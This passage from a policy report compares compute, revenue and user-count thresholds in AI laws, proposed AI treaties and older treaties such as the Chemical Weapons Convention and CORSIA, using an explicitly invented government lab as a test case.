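| Halden (invented) | None | $1.5 billion a year | 2 × 10^26 | None |

### The results

The next table applies each test to these figures. "Probably" means the answer rests on an estimate, usually of training compute. The table shows only whether a developer meets the numerical thresholds, not whether a court could enforce the law against it. The last column shows whether the developer had a designated service at the end of August 2026.

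| Developer | State revenue test | New York's original cost test | FRONTIER Act, large | FRONTIER Act, very large | EU, 10^25 operations | DSA, 45 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes, but not for Gemini |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Meta | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes, but not for its AI models |
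| Mistral | No | Probably not | Probably not | No | Probably | No |
| Moonshot | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Unknown | No | No | Unknown | No |
| Apertus | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Halden (invented) | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless exempt | No |

Google and Meta's status is uncertain only because of compute. Meta's advertising business puts it far above the dollar thresholds that aren't tied to AI spending, and it almost certainly passes the AI-spending ones too. But the largest Meta model with a compute estimate used about 5 × 10^25 operations, half the 10^26 threshold. Whether Meta is a frontier developer therefore depends on newer models such as Muse Spark, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* lists among the current frontier models. A regulator could settle the question by asking Meta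 how much compute it used to train them.

Anthropic passes every test except the user count. About 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year provided 74 percent of its revenue in the twelve months to September 2026, according to Sacra. A developer that sells mainly to businesses can therefore become one of the world's largest without a huge consumer audience. Leaving Anthropic out would be an obvious mistake in a law about catastrophic misuse, but not necessarily in the DSA, which has a different purpose.

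Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users worldwide in August 2026, according to Sacra, but the Commission designated ChatGPT that month and not Gemini. Google has to manage systemic risks because of Search and its other large services. If the Commission is right that a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine, leaving out Gemini is a false negative unless its EU audience is surprisingly small.

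### Covered in Europe but not in America

Mistral and Moonshot probably exceed the EU's compute threshold and probably meet none of the American tests. These shared results point to different errors for the two companies.

Mistral Large 2 used about as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By late 2026, a model of that scale is far behind the frontier, and requiring its developer to assess systemic risks looks increasingly like a false positive. The EU's threshold also covers Inflection-2 and a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, both of which Epoch AI estimates used barely more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's newer model, Mistral Large 3, is far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. By the earlier formula, it would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

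Moonshot's case looks more like a false negative in the American laws. Kimi K3 competes with the leading labs' models at reasoning and long tasks, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) makes a similar point about DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. U.S. government tests had found them far easier to hijack and to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

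The example shows that compute doesn't measure how well a developer controls its model. But weak safeguards don't prove that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and a downloadable model's safeguards can be removed. Changing the American laws' dollar thresholds wouldn't cover Moonshot or DeepSeek, since both fall below the compute threshold. Lowering that threshold to the EU's level would probably cover Moonshot, along with Mistral and Aramco. It might still not cover DeepSeek, which had no model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

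New York's original cost test might have covered companies like these sooner than a test of total spending. It counted only the cost of the final training run, and a company that can learn from the leaders should in theory spend less on experiments and a larger share of its budget on that run. Epoch AI checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. The evidence is inconclusive, because MiniMax's spending fits the theory but Z.ai's does not.

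Apertus meets none of the tests, which is surely the right result today. Its training used about a sixteenth of the American compute threshold, and its makers have published its weights and training data. But it is much closer to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A successor with twice as many parameters, trained on the same amount of data, would use about 1.3 × 10^25. If its makers released it in the EU, they would face the same systemic-risk duties as Google, because the research exclusion wouldn't cover a public release and the open-source exemption doesn't apply above the threshold. That would probably be a false positive, since the makers are a university consortium with no sales to pay for the evaluations.

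### Labs without customers

The state revenue test and the upper FRONTIER Act tiers exclude Safe Superintelligence and Halden, and will keep excluding them however large their training runs become.

*Congress moves at tech pace* credits the FRONTIER Act with fixing this loophole, which the post's author had named after Sutskever, but the bill fixes it only in its lowest tier. The post suggests extending the bill's public register to that tier, which would help because officials would at least know that the lab had trained a frontier model.

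Excluding Safe Superintelligence isn't clearly a mistake. The company may not have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, in which case its exemption under the American tests is justified. But outsiders can't check, and the safety frameworks and risk reports that would show whether it has are required only in tiers the company can't qualify for.

Halden is a clearer false negative because its run uses twice the compute of the American threshold and would cost about $280 million on H100s at $2 an hour. Its $1.5 billion budget passes the large tier's spending condition within a year, but a ministry's appropriation is not ordinarily sales revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives bill may not put Halden in even the lowest tier. It covers entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and models that someone makes available or uses in such commerce, and a laboratory working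 only for its own government could deny meeting those conditions. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which would matter if Halden belonged to the American government.

Halden meets the EU's numerical threshold, but the AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could use any of these exclusions to keep its laboratory outside the Act.

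### How many models cross each line

Law firms often tell clients to expect about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These are the middle estimates from a very wide range in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one roughly as they had been since 2010, estimated how many notable models developers would release each year, and counted how many would exceed a given threshold. In the median scenario, frontier training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and the largest computing cluster costs $200 billion by 2030.

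The low scenario assumes that investment stalls after developers finish the clusters already under construction. In the high one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. Neither extreme is absurd, and they differ by a factor of about eight:

| Models above 10^26 operations | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
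| Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

A second forecast supports the median. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) starts from the total supply of AI computing and divides it among models according to past trends. It forecasts 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence. If Epoch AI's median count grew steadily between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 118 then, which is within that range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The second paper also forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold.

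Actual counts are hard to compare with these forecasts. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations. It estimated that only two of them, xAI's Grok 3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26, and it gave no numerical estimate for eight others. That October, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts saw only a few models above the American threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful.

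The median forecast implies about 17 by then, so the count may be below the forecast. But Crowell & Moring don't list the models, and developers have become less willing to publish the details that estimates depend on, so the count could also be low because some models weren't disclosed.

The forecast also counts something different from what the laws cover. It includes only publicly known models, whereas a frontier developer under the state laws may keep its model secret. It counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions once, though a substantial modification can require a new transparency report. It is also a running total, which makes the workload seem larger than it would be, since going from 30 models to 235 in three years means about 68 new ones a year.

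The number of developers matters more to a regulator than the number of models, because frameworks and audits apply to the company. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the ratio of nearly three models per developer held above 10^26, there would be about 11 frontier developers at the start of 2027 and 85 at the start of 2030. The second figure is probably too high, since the leading companies will keep adding models. Even so, an office that could supervise a dozen companies closely would need to grow several times over, unless its legislature raised the threshold.

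Epoch AI draws the same conclusion about compute thresholds in general. However, raising them has the drawback of first exempting the models just behind the frontier, such as Moonshot's.

### The FRONTIER Act's top tier

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier contains roughly five firms, but it doesn't list them or explain its method. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, refers only to a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office.

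Five is still a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta as the developers with the most resources, and four of them probably qualify on the figures above. xAI is less certain because it may pass $5 billion only if the revenue of its parent, SpaceX, is counted. The bill's faulty definition of affiliates, read literally, might not include a direct parent.

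Other companies could enter the top tier without growing. Microsoft, NVIDIA and ByteDance each have far more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and Epoch AI includes all three among the developers with enough hardware for large-scale training. NVIDIA and ByteDance had models at 1.8 × 10^25 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations on the mid-2025 list, so a run four to six times larger would take either past the compute threshold. If either has spent more than $10 billion on AI development over three years, that run would put it in the top tier.

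Young companies can also reach the thresholds quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic would have met the top tier's revenue condition by April 2026, but probably not in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A startup that spent $50 million on AI development in its first year and grew at Anthropic's pace would pass the large tier's $1 billion in its third year and the top tier's $10 billion in its fifth.

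The spending threshold already does little to separate companies at the upper end. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028 alone, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. That is twelve times what the top tier requires over three years. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold, but that would mostly exclude developers that can easily afford an assessor.

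With five developers in the tier, each licensed assessor would depend on one or two clients for most of its income, and a client that dislikes a report could move to a competitor. The bill's sponsors seem to have foreseen this, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a yearly federal report on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry. Adding Microsoft, NVIDIA and ByteDance would ease the problem a little. Requiring assessments of every large developer would ease it more, and a company spending $1 billion over three years could probably afford them.

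## How existing treaties exempt small actors and laboratories

Governments had to decide how international rules should treat small actors long before anyone proposed an AI treaty. Inspectors under a chemical weapons treaty can't visit every university laboratory, and governments gain little from applying a tax agreement to firms that barely operate abroad. Negotiators have given two reasons for exempting such actors.

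A danger-based exemption covers actors whose activity is too small or too well contained to do the harm that the rules address. A cost-based exemption applies when complying, or checking compliance, would cost more than it is worth. Bradford's formula covers both because it compares the harm a rule prevents with the cost of compliance. Cheaper paperwork weakens the case for a cost-based exemption, while evidence that a small amount can do great damage weakens the case for a danger-based one.

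### Less than 100 grams of a nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets states make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and for protection against chemical attack. Its three schedules list the chemicals that most need monitoring. The UK government (2016) says the schedules rank them roughly by relevance to warfare and degree of commercial use. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no industrial use.

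A laboratory is exempt from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on declaration and routine inspection of Schedule 1 facilities if it makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total, and only for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, according to the provision reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention.

The exemption depends on purpose as well as quantity. Work on protection, such as testing gas masks, doesn't qualify however little of the chemical it uses, presumably because it is so close to military work. The text hosted by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, allows protective work at one site that makes up to 10 kilograms a year, in addition to a state's single small-scale facility. A laboratory that makes more than 100 grams for research or medicine needs its government's approval and may not exceed 10 kilograms. (A laboratory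 that makes exactly 100 grams fits neither paragraph, because one covers "more than 100 g" and the other "less than 100g".)

Inspectors from the OPCW, the organization that carries out the treaty, visit declared sites to check that the declarations are accurate. They have no routine access to exempt laboratories, so each government is responsible for supervising its own. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

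This exemption is based on danger, but only the danger of military use. A hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, although it would be of little use to an army. The limit therefore suits a treaty about warfare much better than one about terrorism or assassination.

For less dangerous chemicals, the convention's thresholds depend on how much a plant site handles in a year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) gives the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2, acts.co.za's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals* gives the declaration threshold for Schedule 3, and NACWC's *Thresholds* lists the inspection thresholds.

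| Chemicals | Site must declare above | OPCW can inspect above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Rest of Schedule 2, part A | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

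The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold only for Schedule 2, although NACWC describes that as the general ratio. A site between the two thresholds has to file a declaration but doesn't have to host inspectors. A Schedule 2 site is open to inspection if it exceeded the higher threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to exceed it in the next year, so it can't avoid a visit by cutting output for a year.

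These thresholds reflect the burden of regulation as well as the danger of the chemicals. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon that factories now use in bulk to make plastics. A 100-gram threshold for phosgene would cover a large part of the chemical industry and leave the OPCW with far more sites than it could visit.

The convention originally made allowances for small production but not for small shipments, so states had to give 30 days' notice before sending any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical to another member. This caused problems for shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories need in tiny amounts for medical and seafood tests. The members added a paragraph that removes the waiting period for medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less of the toxin. The change took effect on October 31, 1999, according to the OPCW's *Chemical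 Weapons Convention*.

The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* describes mismatches between what exporting and importing countries declare for larger shipments. These mismatches make it harder to tell whether a chemical has gone missing.

A quantity threshold can also fail because the substance isn't on the list. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which the schedules didn't yet include. The attack was still illegal, because the schedules guide inspections and don't define chemical weapons, as the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* makes clear. But no facility had to declare Novichok agents under Schedule 1 until the members' decision to add them took effect in June 2020.

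### The revenue line in the global minimum tax

The global minimum tax is the closest international counterpart to the American states' revenue test, although it is not a treaty. More than 135 countries and territories agreed on its outline in October 2021, and the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) contains model rules that they can copy into national law. A multinational group that pays less than 15 percent tax on its profits in a country owes a top-up tax to make up the difference, which the parent company's country normally collects.

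The *OECD GloBE Rules*, as published by TPguidelines, apply to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million in two or more of the four preceding fiscal years. The revenue figure comes from the parent's consolidated accounts, which combine the sales of the companies it controls, so the drafters didn't need a separate test of affiliation. An auditor has usually checked the figure.

The reason for this exemption is the cost of compliance. Groups with revenue above €750 million already had to give tax authorities a country-by-country breakdown of their business, and according to OECD Pillars, a tax information site, the drafters reused the figure to simplify administration. The OECD's official commentary, *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2024), devotes more than 30 pages just to the adjustments that turn accounting profit into profit under the rules. A group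 with modest foreign sales could easily spend more on the new calculation than it owed in tax.

Looking back over four years makes a group's status more stable, but it delays both the start and the end of coverage. The lab in the earlier timeline, which enters the upper tier of the state laws in January 2029, would come under a two-in-four-years test only in 2030, if its sales stayed high. A group whose revenue fell below €750 million in 2031, after many years above it, would remain covered through 2033.

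A covered group can also claim a de minimis exclusion for a country where it does little business. According to OECD Pillars' *De Minimis Exclusion*, the group's revenue there must average less than €10 million, and its profit less than €1 million, over the current year and the two before it. The group must claim the exclusion each year. It must also combine the revenue and profit of all its companies in the country, so three subsidiaries with €4 million in revenue each would not qualify.

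The profit condition limits how much tax revenue the public can lose. At a rate of 15 percent, average profit below €1 million means average tax below €150,000 a year for each group in each country. A revenue condition alone would not keep the loss this low, because a subsidiary that collects patent royalties can earn a large profit on little revenue.

A threshold in euros has to be converted for groups that report in other currencies. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)* lists conversion rules among its later guidance. Countries that write the threshold in their own currency must reset it each year, using the average exchange rate for the previous December. The threshold is therefore about the same in every country, but its value in other currencies changes with exchange rates. A group with steady sales of $850 million has revenue of €810 million when a euro costs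 $1.05 and €720 million when it costs $1.18.

The older reporting rule avoids this movement by fixing each country's threshold in its own currency, which for the United States is $850 million. The tax threshold was set at €750 million to match the reporting rule, but at $1.17 to the euro it is about $878 million, slightly above the US reporting threshold.

National tax authorities check the figures. If the parent's country doesn't collect the top-up tax, other countries where the group operates can collect it instead, which gives the parent's government less reason to stay out. In June 2025, after the US government objected to the system, the G7 countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from its main parts, whatever their size. That exemption leaves a bigger gap than the one the drafters had carefully designed for small groups.

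### Small airlines and new airlines

CORSIA is a carbon-offsetting scheme for international flights, run by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Airlines pay for emission reductions elsewhere to offset growth in the industry's emissions above a baseline. ICAO's *Annex 16, Volume IV, Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation* (2023) sets the standards, which member states put into national law. Tanzania's aviation authority, TCAA, copied the threshold for coverage almost word for word.

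ICAO's carbon offsetting scheme covers an airline if its international flights produce more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. ICAO counts only flights by aircraft with a maximum takeoff mass above 5,700 kilograms and excludes humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. An airline below that threshold doesn't have to monitor, report or offset its emissions.

The 10,000-tonne threshold is low for an airline. Burning a tonne of jet fuel produces about 3.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an aircraft that uses 50 tonnes of fuel to cross the Atlantic emits about 158 tonnes and would pass the threshold on its 64th crossing. The exemption mostly helps operators of business jets and very small airlines, whose emissions wouldn't justify the cost of an outside verifier each year. Somewhat larger airlines get a lighter duty instead of an exemption. They can estimate their emissions with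 a free tool if they emit less than 50,000 tonnes on the routes subject to offsetting.

The treatment of new airlines is more unusual. A new entrant doesn't have to offset its emissions for three years, or until its yearly emissions exceed 0.1 percent of the 2020 total for international flights, if that happens sooner. ICAO's *Procedures for demonstrating compliance with the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme* gives the example of an airline that first exceeds 10,000 tonnes in 2026:

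| Year | Monitoring and reporting | Offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Optional | Exempt |
| 2027 and 2028 | Required | Exempt |
| 2029 onward | Required | Required |

This gives the airline time to establish itself, but officials start receiving verified figures after the first year. The American state laws do roughly the reverse for a frontier lab without revenue.

The 0.1 percent limit stops a newcomer from growing very large while exempt. The limit is lower than it would have been if based on a normal year, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020. Established airlines can't restart the exemption period by moving their routes to a new company, because an operator doesn't count as a new entrant if any part of its activity continues another operator's earlier activity.

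The state an airline belongs to reviews its reports, and ICAO (2026) requires states to identify which of their airlines are still in the exempt period. A mistake in either step can change how much the rest of the industry must offset, because ICAO calculates that amount from the reports.

CORSIA's main problems have had little to do with these exemptions. After the pandemic cut air traffic in 2020, ICAO changed the baseline to exclude that year. Traffic stayed low for several years, and no airline had to offset any emissions for 2021 through 2023, so an exemption in those years would have spared a small airline only the paperwork.

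### Laboratory uses of banned chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it allows laboratories to keep using many of them. The exemption depends on what a chemical is used for, not on the size of the user, so a university and a multinational drug company have the same rights.

*Extension of the Laboratory and Analytical Use Exemption*, an archived American notice, explains that environmental laws require tests of water, air and soil, and that testers may need a pure sample of a banned substance to calibrate their equipment. Other permitted uses include biochemical research and dissolving substances for chemical analysis, according to the conditions reproduced by FindLaw (2025).

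Suppliers must sell the chemicals at high purity, in cylinders smaller than 3 liters or in tiny glass ampoules, labeled for laboratory use only. These conditions discourage diversion because someone who wanted to refill old air conditioners would have to buy expensive laboratory-grade gas in small cylinders.

The exemption is based on low danger and on a test of need that the other regimes lack. Laboratories use far less of these chemicals than refrigerators and spray cans once did, but parties to the protocol can end the exemption for a use when a good substitute exists. From 2002, they ended it for testing for oil in water, testing for tar in road-paving materials, and forensic fingerprinting.

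Withdrawing more uses proved difficult because official test methods kept requiring the banned chemicals. A laboratory may know of a good alternative, but a court or regulator may accept only results from the standard method. In 1995, the parties asked governments to press their standards bodies to review these methods. By 2009, an expert panel had identified alternatives for many procedures, which UNEP's *Decision XXI/6* lists, but the parties had to repeat the request. Five years later, UNEP's *Decision XXVI/5* referred back to both requests.

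The parties also made the exemption indefinite. They at first renewed it for limited periods, and the 2014 decision extended it only to the end of 2021. In 2018, UNEP's *Decision XXX/8* added another group of chemicals, hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which laboratories would still need after 2020. A year later, UNEP's *Decision XXXI/5* dropped the end date. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2021) then extended the American exemption indefinitely, except for uses that the agency has found nonessential.

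Dropping the end date saves the parties from repeatedly debating small quantities, but it also shifts the burden of making a case from those who want to keep the exemption to those who want to end it. The test methods changed slowly, so the earlier arrangement had some merit.

### Research under the Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Unlike some proposed AI treaties, which set compute thresholds, it has no numerical threshold for which developers it covers. Governments are to adjust their measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, so a startup gets no relief for being small.

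Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) exempts research and development on AI systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that tests an unfinished hiring system on real applicants would probably lose the exemption, as it would under the EU's AI Act.

The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds two qualifications. Once a system becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention too, so a developer that ignored the rules during research may have to redo work. Governments must also share relevant information about risks that arise in research, even though the treaty does not cover the research itself.

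The exclusion is based on the assumption that an unreleased system poses little danger because it can't yet affect anyone's rights. That is reasonable for a system that decides who gets a loan, but much less convincing for a powerful model that a developer keeps for internal use. It is also unclear from the text whether use by the developer's own staff makes a system "available for use". The convention also excludes national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect national security, so Halden, the invented government laboratory, could avoid it in several ways.

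Governments can either apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures", and they must declare which they have chosen. Norway chose direct application and Ukraine chose other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the act's relief for smaller firms will apply there even though the convention contains no such relief.

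Each government also appoints its own overseers and reports to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but can't inspect developers. When the United Kingdom signed the convention, critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* complained of loopholes and a lack of enforcement.

The convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on May 15, 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU isn't a member state, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including three member states. The convention would take effect three to four months later. Nobody can yet tell how well the research exclusion works, because no government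 has had to apply it under the treaty.

### One tonne per country

Many small exempt actors can do a lot of harm together, even if each does very little. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this by limiting the total amount of certain chemicals each country may hold.

| Exemption | Main reason | Limit on the exempt total |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories making under 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals | Low danger | Counts toward 1 tonne per country |
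| Groups below €750 million under the minimum tax | Cost | None |
| Airlines below 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide | Cost | None |
| New airlines | Cost, while they establish themselves | None, but each has its own limit |
| Laboratory uses under the Montreal Protocol | Low danger and need | None, but states report quantities |
| AI research before release | Low danger | None |

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time for all permitted purposes combined, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. Chemicals made in exempt laboratories count toward both limits, so a government can't build up a military stockpile by spreading production across hundreds of them.

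In practice, exempt laboratories together produce far less than the cap. If a country had 500 of them and each made 99 grams a year, their total would be 49.5 kilograms, about 5 percent of the cap. More than 10,000 such laboratories would be needed to exceed it.

The cap is also hard to verify, because exempt laboratories don't declare what they make and the OPCW can add up only the declared part of a country's total. To be sure it is complying, a government has to collect the remaining figures itself. It could cheat by leaving them out, and other members would need intelligence or a challenge inspection to find out.

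CORSIA treats its exempt total in nearly the opposite way. Each airline multiplies its emissions by a growth factor to find how much it must offset. The growth factor is the share of the industry's emissions that exceeds the baseline, and ICAO leaves new entrants out of that calculation while they are exempt. Suppose the baseline is 100 million tonnes, established airlines emit 110 million, and exempt newcomers emit 5 million. The growth factor is 10/110, or 9.1 percent, so the established airlines offset 10 million tonnes. If ICAO included the newcomers, the factor would be 15/115, or 13 percent, and the established airlines would offset 14.3 million.

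Leaving the newcomers out is fair to their competitors, who would otherwise pay for emissions they didn't cause. But then nobody offsets the newcomers' 5 million tonnes, and the scheme doesn't limit how large that figure can become if many airlines start up at once.

The Montreal Protocol has a weaker safeguard that takes little effort. Under UNEP's *Decision IX/17*, governments report each year how much of the ozone-depleting substances they produce and consume for laboratory uses. If the reports show that the total is growing, the parties can narrow the exemption, but only by agreement.

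A cap works only against harm that accumulates. Limiting a country to 1 tonne makes a military arsenal much harder to build, and limiting total emissions would slow warming. But a cap doesn't stop a murderer from obtaining 99 grams from a single laboratory, because that harm doesn't depend on how much other laboratories have made. Governments have to address that danger at the laboratory, through licences, locks and checks on staff, and the 100-gram exemption leaves those measures entirely to national law.

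## Exempting startups and academics in an AI treaty

Researchers have drafted several treaties to limit advanced AI, but no government has adopted one. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until developers know how to build it safely. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

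### What the 2025 draft restricts

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Any training between 10^22 operations and the bans | Above 10^22 operations | Report in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors, accept monitoring |
| Any smaller training run | Up to 10^22 operations | No oversight |
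| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declare it and keep it in a monitored facility |

People could go on using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had already trained above 10^24 operations by mid-2025.

These limits are much lower than those in current laws. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million and one of 10^22 about $14,000. The American state laws start at runs that cost about $140 million. A small company or a university department is therefore much more likely to need an exemption from this draft than from any of those laws.

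Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit numbers, with which an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second. On those assumptions, their arithmetic is right:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds × 7.3 days ≈ 10^22 operations

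With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilization, the same chips would take 18 days to reach the level where monitoring begins and five years to reach the ban. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitoring level, but five years is impractically long to wait to reach the ban.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same limits to exclude most household and personal use. The limits don't exclude much academic use. A single server with eight of the newer B200 chips is about as fast as 18 H100s. A department that bought one would have to declare it, and might have to move it to a monitored data center and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since many customers already rent computing this way.

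The draft has no exemption for small firms, universities or nonprofits. Its exceptions depend on a system's purpose. The technical body that runs the agreement could authorize larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

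The treaty would restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, even if the research needed very little computing power. The technical body would divide restricted research into controlled topics, which governments would monitor, and prohibited topics, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. A machine learning professor could therefore face tighter limits than a startup that builds a medical app.

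### Where other proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The four are the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button". Some of the limits apply to a cluster's speed in operations per second, which the table converts into H100s.

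| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 operations, or 16 H100s | 10^24 operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 operations, or about 100 H100s | 10^27 operations, or about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 operations, or about 1,000 H100s | 10^27 operations, or about 100,000 H100s |

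None of these thresholds measures revenue, spending or users. Koopmanschap and Barten set out to list compute thresholds, so the proposals may contain other kinds. But *International Agreements on AI Safety*, an earlier review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), found that most proposals regulate models above a certain amount of training compute, with suggestions ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The alternatives it lists are a model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and expected abilities, which all describe the model rather than its developer.

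The thresholds are far from settled. Miotti co-wrote both the 2023 proposal, which set a threshold of 10^21, and *A Narrow Path*, whose lowest training threshold is 10,000 times higher. Some proposals would let a joint international laboratory train larger models than anyone else may, but that exemption wouldn't help a startup or a university.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, largely avoids the question of exemptions by regulating only the frontier. Governments would closely oversee training runs above about 10^26 operations and raise the threshold over time, and an international agency would monitor their systems. Belfield expects this to involve only 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because no startup or academic group could afford the largest runs. Investors have since given some young labs billions of dollars, so this reasoning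 now applies better to universities than to startups.

The next table applies the training thresholds in three of these proposals to new runs of various sizes. The first two runs are invented, and the others match models discussed earlier, including the one trained by Halden, the invented government laboratory.

| New training run | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
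| University experiment, 8 × 10^21 | Free | Free | Free |
| Startup's language model, 5 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Free | Free |
| Apertus, 6.3 × 10^24 | Banned | Free | Free |
| Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Banned | Needs a licence | Free |
| Halden, 2 × 10^26 | Banned | Needs a licence | Close oversight |

A treaty has little need to exempt small developers unless its thresholds are low. Low thresholds would affect thousands of them, so the drafters would have to decide whether to adopt a size test from domestic law.

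### Domestic tests as treaty terms

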